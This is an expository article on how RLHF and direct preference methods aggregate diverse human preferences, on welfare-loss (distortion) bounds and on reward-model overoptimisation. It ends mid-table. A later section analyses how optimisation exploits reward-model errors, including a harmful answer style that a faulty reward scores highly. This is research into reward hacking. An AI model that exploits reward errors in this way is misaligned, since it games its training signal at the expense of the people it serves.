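# Welfare Loss from Optimising Against Learned Preference Models, and Policy-Level Alternatives to Scalar Reward

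## From pairwise comparisons to a trained policy

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate answers that experts wrote. Next, in preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they choose. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fits a scalar reward, one number per response, to the pooled comparisons from everyone, then trains the model to produce high-reward responses.

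RLHF has a good record on tasks where the people comparing responses largely agree. Where they disagree, the reward still combines their preferences into a single number per response, and the trained model can leave people worse off on average than some other model would have. It can even leave them worse off than the starting model. Whether it does depends on how people choose, what the fitted reward captures from their choices, and how strongly training optimises that reward.

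### What people's choices record

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example of a pairwise comparison in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. An annotator picks the better response, and the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one become a row in the dataset.

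For a fixed prompt, the rows of data estimate the *population preference* P(y beats y'), the probability that a person drawn at random from the target population, the people the model is meant to serve, prefers response y to response y'. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), notes that most methods use nothing else from the data. A small sample of annotators stands in for the target population, so the developer has to generalise from the rated responses and curated prompts to new ones, and from the annotators to everybody else. If the annotators come mostly from one part of the population, collecting more comparisons from them will only estimate that part's preferences more precisely.

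To say whether people end up better off, one needs something behind the choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person i a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 for every response. (Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers.) The *average welfare* of a response is the mean of u_i(y) over the population:

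W(y) = average over people i of u_i(y)

A policy π is a probability distribution over responses, such as the one a language model defines for a fixed prompt. Its average welfare W(π) is the mean of W(y) over responses y drawn from π.

The usual link from utilities to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Person i picks y over y' with probability

σ(β · (u_i(y) − u_i(y'))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

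Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. The comparison sharpness β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 10, a person whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and a person whose utilities differ by 0.8 almost never picks the worse one. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a random utility model, in which each person perceives every option's utility plus an independent random error and picks the option with the higher perceived utility. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly.

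The population preference is then the average of these individual probabilities, and it can favour the answer with lower average welfare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For illustration, suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, with utility 0.5 for an answer that mentions the grant and 0.6 for one that omits it. The other 20% get 0.9 from the mention and 0.1 from the omission. Average welfare is 0.58 with the grant and 0.50 without it, but at β = 10 omission wins 58.5% of comparisons. The poorer students choose the mention almost every time, but each of their votes counts the same as anyone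 else's, however much more they have at stake.

### Fitting one reward to everybody

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number r(y). The developer fits it by minimising the logistic loss, which for each recorded comparison is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. If everyone had the same utilities u, with enough data the fit would recover β·u plus a constant, so the developer would have measured what people want.

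With a mixed population, there may be no such reward to recover. Suppose half of the people have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 for responses a, b and c, the other half are indifferent, and β = 4. Then a beats b 69% of the time, and b beats c 69% of the time. Under a single Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along the chain, so a should beat c 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models. Gölz and colleagues use the term "mythical user" for the person the fitted reward describes.

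Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the logistic loss picks the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true population preferences. The closest model is the one with the lowest KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, with each pair weighted by how often annotators saw it. One sufficient condition for an exact fit is that, given the prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources, as when a developer builds pairs from a "good" generator and a "bad" one. Ordinary annotation, where both responses come from the same model and people disagree about them, does not guarantee an exact fit.

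### Why the fitted reward ranks by Borda score

"The closest Bradley–Terry model" is still rather abstract. There is a more concrete answer, and its proof takes only a few lines.

Let μ be the comparison distribution, from which the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. The *Borda score* of y is the probability that y beats a rival drawn from μ:

Borda(y) = Σ_z μ(z) · P(y beats z)

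with a response counted as beating itself half the time. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century French theorist of elections. Now idealise. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, and the reward model can give each response any score it likes, independently of the others. The loss becomes

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) μ(z) P(y beats z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

Differentiate with respect to the score of one response y. That score enters L twice, once where y wins and once where y loses. Since P(z beats y) = 1 − P(y beats z), the two parts combine into

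∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · Σ_z μ(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)]

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every y. Write r̂ for the fitted reward. Then

Σ_z μ(z) · σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side equals f(r̂(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z μ(z) · σ(t − r̂(z)). Each term of f strictly increases with t, so f does too. A response therefore has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fitted model matches every response's average win rate exactly, although its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, as some must be in the example with a, b and c.

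The argument requires a minimum at finite scores. Gölz and colleagues note that one exists if every response beats every other at least once in the data, which will eventually happen when people choose with some noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding a small penalty on large scores, and assume all pairs are equally likely to appear.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity between predicted and actual average win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated something close to the modern theorem in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. This application matters most here because it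 covers a population whose members want different things.

Borda scores favour broad acceptability over strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people choose without noise and all rivals are equally likely, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile rank in each person's own ordering. The size of the utility gaps between ranks makes no difference. Borda order and welfare order still agree if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two diverge sharply in a synthetic test where options run from 0 to 1 and an option's utility equals its position up to 0.8. Beyond 0.8, half the choices reflect a utility of twice the position and half reflect a utility of zero. Average welfare keeps rising along the whole line, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The reward they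 fitted closely followed the Borda score.

The ranking also depends on μ, which does not reflect anyone's preferences. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. One group's utilities, which are not normalised to between 0 and 1, are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility. But if annotators see the first two responses equally often, raising the third one's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% moves the first response to the top of the ranking. Even unlimited data would not prevent this, because changing μ changes the quantity being estimated.

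The Borda theorem describes the ideal result of minimising the loss, and reward models can depart from it in practice for two reasons. First, many developers collapse several annotators' answers on a pair into one majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues observe that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Second, a real reward model is a network whose parameters tie all the scores together, so training cannot set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the fitted model can score one response above another even if every annotator prefers the other.

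### From a reward to a policy

The developer now trains the policy to raise the reward without straying too far from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is to choose π to maximise

Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only around the kind of responses it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Other work uses different letters for the weight λ, including β and τ. Some theoretical work replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which leads to the same family of solutions.

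The solution has a closed form:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. Everything collapses to −λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ) + λ · log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is largest, at zero, only when π equals π_λ.

For two responses the formula says that training multiplies their odds by exp(reward gap/λ). The division by λ inside an exponential is what makes small gaps matter. In the Pell Grant example, omission won 58.5% of comparisons, and with only two responses the Bradley–Terry fit is exact, so the reward gap is log(0.585/0.415), or about 0.34. Start from a reference policy that mentions the grant half the time:

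| λ | Odds of omission multiplied by | Answers that omit the grant | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 50% | 0.540 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 58.5% | 0.533 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 76% | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 97% | 0.503 |
| 0.05 | 950 | 99.9% | 0.500 |

At λ = 1, the policy omits the grant as often as the population prefers omission. At λ = 0.1, it almost always omits the grant, even though only a modest majority prefers omission, so the poorer students rarely hear about the money.

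The reward model in this example predicts people's comparisons perfectly, so a developer who tested it on fresh comparisons would find nothing wrong. Yet in every row, training lowers average welfare below where it began. The test therefore has to be the welfare of the final policy. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model with attractive properties need not produce a policy that shares them, and that strong optimisation can magnify an aggregation error that looked minor in the reward.

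### Methods that skip the reward model

It's natural to hope that the trouble lies in the intermediate reward model, and that training the policy straight from the comparisons would avoid it. The best-known method of that kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Their derivation starts from the closed form above and turns it around:

r(y) = λ · log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ · log Z

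Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and up to a constant one can read that reward off the policy. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the awkward constant log Z cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, which for each comparison is

−log σ(λ · log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − λ · log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)))

A developer can minimise the DPO loss like any classification loss, without a separate reward network or sampling from the model during training. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better.

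DPO minimises the same logistic loss as before, but with the reward written in terms of the policy, so searching over policies is equivalent to searching over rewards. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO implicitly optimises the RLHF objective. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods share an optimum even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, whatever the population preferences are, provided that a finite best-fitting reward exists. Shirali and colleagues note that DPO therefore raises the probability of responses relative to the reference policy in order of their Borda scores.

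The equivalence holds at the optimum, but actual training runs can differ. If three annotators compare a pair of responses on which the population splits 80 to 20, all three will agree about half the time. When they do, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and DPO drives the losing response's probability towards zero however large the penalty weight λ is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF partly avoids this because its reward model underfits, which keeps the gap finite, so the penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. In their small experiments with three possible responses, DPO converged on the winning response at every penalty weight they tried.

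Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which drops the Bradley–Terry assumption altogether. It maximises the policy's expected win rate against responses drawn from μ, minus the usual penalty:

Σ_y π(y) · Borda(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

IPO therefore uses the Borda score directly as the reward, whereas RLHF and DPO reach it through a fitted reward. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/λ). Because Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref when the data are one-sided. If there are only two responses, equally likely under both μ and π_ref, and one always beats the other, IPO at λ = 1 gives the winner 62% of the probability, while DPO would give it all.

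That improves stability, but IPO still shifts probability toward the same answer. In the Pell Grant example, with μ split evenly between the two answers, IPO at λ = 0.1 omits the grant in 70% of answers, against 97% for RLHF and DPO. IPO's share also approaches 100% as λ shrinks further. Direct methods skip the reward model, but each still reduces the whole table of population preferences to one number per response before assigning probability. A method that keeps the table needs a different target, such as the one in Nash learning, which is a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time.

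## The welfare loss that comparison data make unavoidable

Keeping the whole table of population preferences does not guarantee a good choice either, because win rates do not determine average welfare. Two populations can have the same win rates but be best served by different responses. More comparisons of the same kind won't show which population is the real one, so every method that learns from such comparisons risks some welfare loss.

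### Why strong preferences count for too little

Take β = log 99, about 4.6, so that a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Suppose 18% of people value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while the other 82% value b at 0.1 and a at 0. People in the small group nearly always pick a. People in the large group have little at stake, so their choices are noisy, and they pick a 38.7% of the time. Altogether, a wins

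0.18 × 0.99 + 0.82 × 0.387 ≈ 49.6%

of comparisons. Yet the average welfare of a is 0.18, against 0.082 for b.

A policy that gives each response half the time has an average welfare of 0.131. RLHF moves this policy towards b, and average welfare falls towards 0.082 as the KL penalty weakens. Mild optimisation does little harm, because the fitted reward gap is only 0.0175 and the penalty weight λ must fall to about 0.005 before b makes up 97% of answers. But RLHF lowers average welfare at every λ. The scalar reward does not cause this loss, since Nash learning would also choose b, because always giving b is the only policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

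The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. A gap of 0.1 raises a person's chance of picking the better response 11 percentage points above one half. At that rate, a gap of 1 would raise it by 113 points, but the most it can rise is 50, and it actually rises 49. Per unit of utility, the large group's mild preferences therefore count 2.3 times as much as the small group's strong ones.

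When between 9.1% and 18.7% of people value a at 1, b wins most comparisons even though a has the higher average welfare. At 15%, for instance, a wins 47.8% of comparisons but has almost 1.8 times the average welfare of b, so the example doesn't depend on a near tie.

### One win rate, three populations

A developer who knew about this problem might decide to favour narrow losers like a. That would work for the population above, but other populations produce the same 49.6%:

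| Population | Average welfare of a | Average welfare of b |
|---|---|---|
| 18% value a at 1; 82% value b at 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.082 |
| Everyone values a at 0.500 and b at 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| 19.5% value b at 1; 80.5% value a at 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.195 |

If everyone is nearly indifferent, the choice hardly matters. If the people with strong preferences favour b, choosing a loses more than half of the achievable welfare. Even a billion comparisons, each from a different person, would look the same in all three cases.

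Halpern and colleagues state the general result: unless the link from utility gaps to choice probabilities is linear, win rates cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average welfare, even when there are only two. It's easy to see why a linear link would help. If each person picked y over y' with probability 1/2 + c · (u_i(y) − u_i(y')), for some constant c, averaging over people would give

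P(y beats y') = 1/2 + c · (W(y) − W(y'))

and the response that won more often would always have the higher average welfare. Gölz and colleagues point to a voting model from Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia that has this property. Each person's utilities sum to one, and the person votes for a single option with probability equal to its utility, so an option's vote count is an unbiased estimate of its total utility. With a logistic link, averaging over people mixes up how many prefer a response with how much they prefer it.

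### Distortion and its origin in voting theory

No method can always find the best response, so it is useful to know how far short a method might fall. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) studied this question for elections in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. Voters may have exact utilities for the candidates, but a voting rule uses only their rankings, so the winner may have much lower total utility than another candidate. The paper's measure of this shortfall, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average welfare. When developers limit the KL divergence from the reference policy, "achievable" covers only policies within that limit.

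Much of social choice theory takes rankings as given and judges voting rules by axioms, such as never electing a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) instead took a utilitarian view in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, asking which rules perform best when judged by welfare. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) survey fifteen years of research on this approach in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, including work on committee selection, participatory budgeting and matching.

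The classical results assume that voters rank candidates without error. If 51% of voters slightly prefer b and 49% value a at 1 and b at 0, b wins and the distortion has no limit, so researchers usually rule out such cases by making each voter's utilities sum to one. Even then, as Alipour and Goyal (2026) recount in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, the lowest distortion that any deterministic rule can guarantee grows with m², where m is the number of candidates. Plurality, which counts only first choices, achieves that rate, while Borda and Copeland have no finite bound. Rules that randomise do better, but their distortion still grows at least as fast as √m. These guarantees are worthless for a language model because it can give an enormous number of responses.

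Noise in voters' rankings reduces the welfare loss. A voter who ranks without error gives the same ranking whether the gap between two candidates is tiny or huge, but a Bradley–Terry voter who barely prefers one candidate answers almost at random, so weak preferences partly cancel out across the population. Alipour and Goyal show that with noisy rankings, the distortion of both Borda and Copeland stays below a limit that depends on β but not on m. They compare their setting to smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the worst input and random noise then perturbs it.

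### Bounding welfare by win rates

Win rates do not determine average welfare, but they do constrain it. The main tool is what Gölz and colleagues call their linearisation lemma. It uses two straight lines through the point where the utility gap is zero. One is the tangent to the choice curve, with slope T = β/4. The other is the chord to the point where the gap is 1, with slope C = σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 4.6, T is about 1.15 and C is 0.49. For any two responses, the lemma gives

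C · W(y) − T · W(y') ≤ P(y beats y') − 1/2 ≤ T · W(y) − C · W(y')

The proof first bounds one person's chance of picking y. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the logistic curve bends downwards, so it lies below the tangent and above the chord. If the person likes y at least as much as y', the tangent bound means that their chance of picking y exceeds one half by at most T · (u(y) − u(y')). This is at most T · u(y) − C · u(y'), because C is smaller than T and utilities are never negative. If the person likes y' more, the chord bound means that their chance of picking y falls short of one half by at least C · (u(y') − u(y)), which leads to the same upper limit. Averaging over the population replaces each person's utilities with average welfare and proves the right-hand inequality. Swapping y and y' proves the left-hand one.

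Suppose y wins at least half of its comparisons with y'. Then the right-hand side cannot be negative, so

W(y')/W(y) ≤ T/C = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 at β = log 99. A response that holds its own against the best one therefore has at least 43% of the best one's average welfare. In the opening example, b had 46%, close to the worst that the lemma allows.

### When every comparison is a coin flip

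Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a ratio below T/C when there are many responses and each person supplies one comparison. They do this by constructing populations in which the comparisons carry no information.

Take m responses and pick one of them, a. A share θ of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other response at a small amount h. Choose θ so that the two groups cancel out exactly:

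θ · (σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − θ) · (σ(βh) − 1/2)

Then a wins half of its comparisons with each other response. Everyone is indifferent among the others, so those comparisons are also even. The average welfare of a is θ, and that of any other response is (1 − θ) · h. Dividing one by the other and substituting for θ gives

W(a)/W(other) = (σ(βh) − 1/2) / (h · (σ(β) − 1/2))

As h shrinks, (σ(βh) − 1/2)/h approaches β/4, and the ratio approaches T/C. At β = 4.6 and h = 0.1, the minority is 18.7% of the population and the ratio is 2.30. At h = 0.01, the minority is 2.3% and the ratio is 2.34.

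The data would be a series of fair coin flips whichever of the m responses was the valuable one, so a method's output can't depend on which one it is. Because the probabilities it assigns must sum to one, it gives at least one response a probability of 1/m or less on average. If that response is the valuable one and m is large, the method almost always misses it. Guessing at random gives a ratio of 1.40 with two responses, 2.07 with ten and 2.31 with a hundred.

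The bound depends on β as follows:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of best achievable welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 3.46 | 29% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Hiring more careful annotators makes the unavoidable welfare loss worse, because the more careful they are, the less their choices reveal about how strongly they prefer one response, even though the choices still show which one they prefer. But when choices are noisier, developers need more comparisons to estimate welfare equally well.

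Nash learning achieves the bound exactly, so no higher bound can hold for all methods. Alipour and Goyal prove a higher bound for methods that always return a single response and use only win margins rounded to a fixed precision. For large β, the distortion of these methods is at least about 5β/8, a quarter above the general bound of β/2.

These ratios compare a method with the best achievable policy, not with the model before training. In the coin-flip populations, no method can guarantee better results than a starting policy that gives every response equally often, though training doesn't have to make that policy worse.

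### What a method would need to escape the bound

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that choosing pairs adaptively does not avoid the welfare loss, because each answer is still equally likely to favour either response, whichever pair the developer asks about. Giving different users different responses does not avoid it either, if what the developer knows about the users is unrelated to their preferences.

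A second comparison from the same person can help. In the coin-flip population with h = 0.1, people who pick a over one response are disproportionately those who love it. If each person's answers are independent given their utilities, a wins both comparisons 31% of the time when the same person compares it with two other responses. The figure for any other response is 25%. A method that tracked which answers came from the same person could use this difference to find a, but standard RLHF, DPO and Nash learning pool the answers and discard this information.

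For two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the same bound for a narrower class of methods. The class contains every method that gives probability of at most 1/m to a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to each of the others by majority. Borda and maximal lotteries both belong to it. The proof raises the large group's utility for the other responses very slightly, so that response *a* narrowly loses every contest while its average welfare is still about 2.34 times that of any other response.

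Gölz and colleagues suggest that a rule outside the class would arguably be unnatural, but that depends on the aim. For these populations, a developer who wants to maximise average welfare needs a rule that sometimes picks a Condorcet loser. Someone who thinks a response that most people reject should never win would not count the difference as a loss.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The bound is a ratio, so it depends on where the utility scale puts zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the opening example changes no choices but raises the average welfare of a and b to 1.18 and 1.082. The ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.09, though people still lose the same amount of welfare when they get b instead of a. A distortion of 2.34 is therefore alarming only if a utility of zero means something like a worthless response. The worst ratios also arise where there is little welfare to lose. At h =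 0.01, a has an average welfare of 0.023 and the others have 0.010. Among the coin-flip populations at β = 4.6, the absolute gap is largest when h is about 0.36, where it is about 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1 and the ratio is 1.9.

Setting h = 1/(m − 1) makes each person's utilities sum to one, the scale used in the classical literature, and the bound still holds. The construction fails if the scale instead requires each person's favourite response to be worth exactly 1, because the large group can then no longer have only mild preferences.

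A more serious difficulty is that average welfare adds up different people's utilities, so a gap of 0.1 has to mean the same for everyone, and choices can't confirm that it does. In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on β times the utility gap, so a person with β = 0.46 and a gap of 1 has the same choice probabilities as a person with β = 4.6 and a gap of 0.1. The 82% in the opening example might care about b as much as the 18% care about a, but answer carelessly. The average welfare of b would then be 0.82, and b would be the right choice by a wide margin. Asking each person for more comparisons would not show whether this is the case.

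Noisy choices are thus evidence of weak preference only if everyone shares the same β, as Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues both assume. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. People with limited attention may choose almost at random because a difference is hard to notice, even when it matters a great deal to them. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats a difference that is hard to notice the same way as one that matters little, as a small reward gap, which is dangerous if a response's worst flaws are well hidden.

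If β can vary without limit, the guarantee disappears. Suppose almost everyone values a at 1 but answers nearly at random, while a few people value the other responses slightly and answer very consistently. With the right balance between the groups, every win rate is again one half, and the ratio of average welfare can be arbitrarily large. The figure of 2.34 is therefore a lower bound on the possible loss, and reaching it requires an assumption that we can't verify from comparison data alone.

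But distortion describes the worst population, and most populations may lose much less. Brodkey and colleagues prove a tighter bound for any policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. The bound depends on the difference between the welfare people would get if each received their own favourite response and the welfare they get from the best single policy. At β = 4.6, an unbeaten policy's average welfare is below the best policy's by at most 1.34 times that difference. If everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the difference is zero and no welfare is lost.

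They also measured distortion on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. At β = 4, where the worst-case bound is 2.07, they computed Nash learning's distortion separately for six overlapping groups. The highest group average was 1.27. Having only four coffees and a tight KL limit restricted how much welfare could be lost, so the result is weaker evidence about open-ended questions, where a model can choose among far more responses.

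## How optimisation magnifies errors in a learned preference model

So far, the fitted reward has been the one that unlimited comparisons would produce. A real developer has limited comparisons, so the reward is wrong about some responses. Training raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, including those scored too high by mistake. This can leave people worse off even if they all want the same thing. *Overoptimisation* means that the policy keeps scoring higher under the learned reward or preference model while its true quality stalls or falls.

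### The rise and fall of true reward

Detecting overoptimisation requires measuring true quality many times during training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

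They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

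reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the best KL wipes out the whole gain. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, and its gain disappears at about 7.4 times the best KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

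Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not raise the gold reward, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

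Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising with the proxy score. For it to fall, the errors must get worse among the highest-scoring responses.

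Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it on newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

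The peak gain in gold reward grew in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the square root. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

A simple model accounts for the slow growth. Let the true rewards of responses be independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy within K nats of the reference policy cannot raise the average reward by more than s · √(2K). The data impose a limit too. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the best possible result is to pick the best of those 2M. Together,

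gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million support 5.4. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Under the formula, a developer with a million comparisons has nothing to gain beyond 14.5 nats.

This bound explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. A response that appears in no comparison gets the average score, so optimisation does not favour it. On average, a policy's true reward equals its score on this proxy, so overoptimisation never occurs. A neural network trained on comparisons lacks this guarantee and can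 give a very high score to a response unlike anything in its data.

Their experiments also overstate what a developer could achieve. For each proxy, they found the peak using the gold reward, which a real developer doesn't have. They also reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

### Why a low training error is not enough

Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons until its error is very low may not prevent these problems, because the test responses come from the same distribution as the training data and optimisation then moves the policy away from that distribution. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

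If the training distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough error in the learned preference model provably guarantees low regret. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and language models can produce so many responses that this probability is practically zero.

Even when a reward model's average error is as small as is realistic, optimising against it can produce a bad policy if that policy's responses are rare enough in the training data. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, with refusing a dangerous request worth 1 and helping with it worth 0. A reward model scores everything correctly except for one style of harmful answer, which it scores 2. If that style makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the model's average error is 0.0002, but a policy that maximises its reward will always answer in that style. Fluri and colleagues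 give the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space.

Collecting data on the odd style would fix this case, but there may be many other such styles. If a developer accepts an average error of 1% and there are 100 harmful styles with no responses in common, at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less. A reward model can be badly wrong about that style and still stay within the 1% limit. So if there are enough such styles, no training distribution is safe.

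These worst-case results show that some reward model with a low error leads to a bad policy, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can keep small errors from changing the policy much. Suppose the reference policy in the example above uses the odd style once in 10,000 answers, and the penalty weight λ is 0.05. If the faulty score were 1.1, only slightly above the score for refusing, training would multiply the odds of the style by e², about 7, and the style would remain very rare. With a score of 2, training multiplies the odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, and the policy uses the harmful style more than 99.99% of the time.

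How much optimisation magnifies errors depends on how large they become as they get rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

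The reason is that KL charges very little for making a rare event slightly less rare. If a response has probability q under the reference policy, raising its probability to p costs about p · log(p/q). Suppose that a share 1/x² of responses have a reward above x. The table shows two ways to raise the average reward by at least 10:

| Responses made more likely | Share before | Share after | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
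|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
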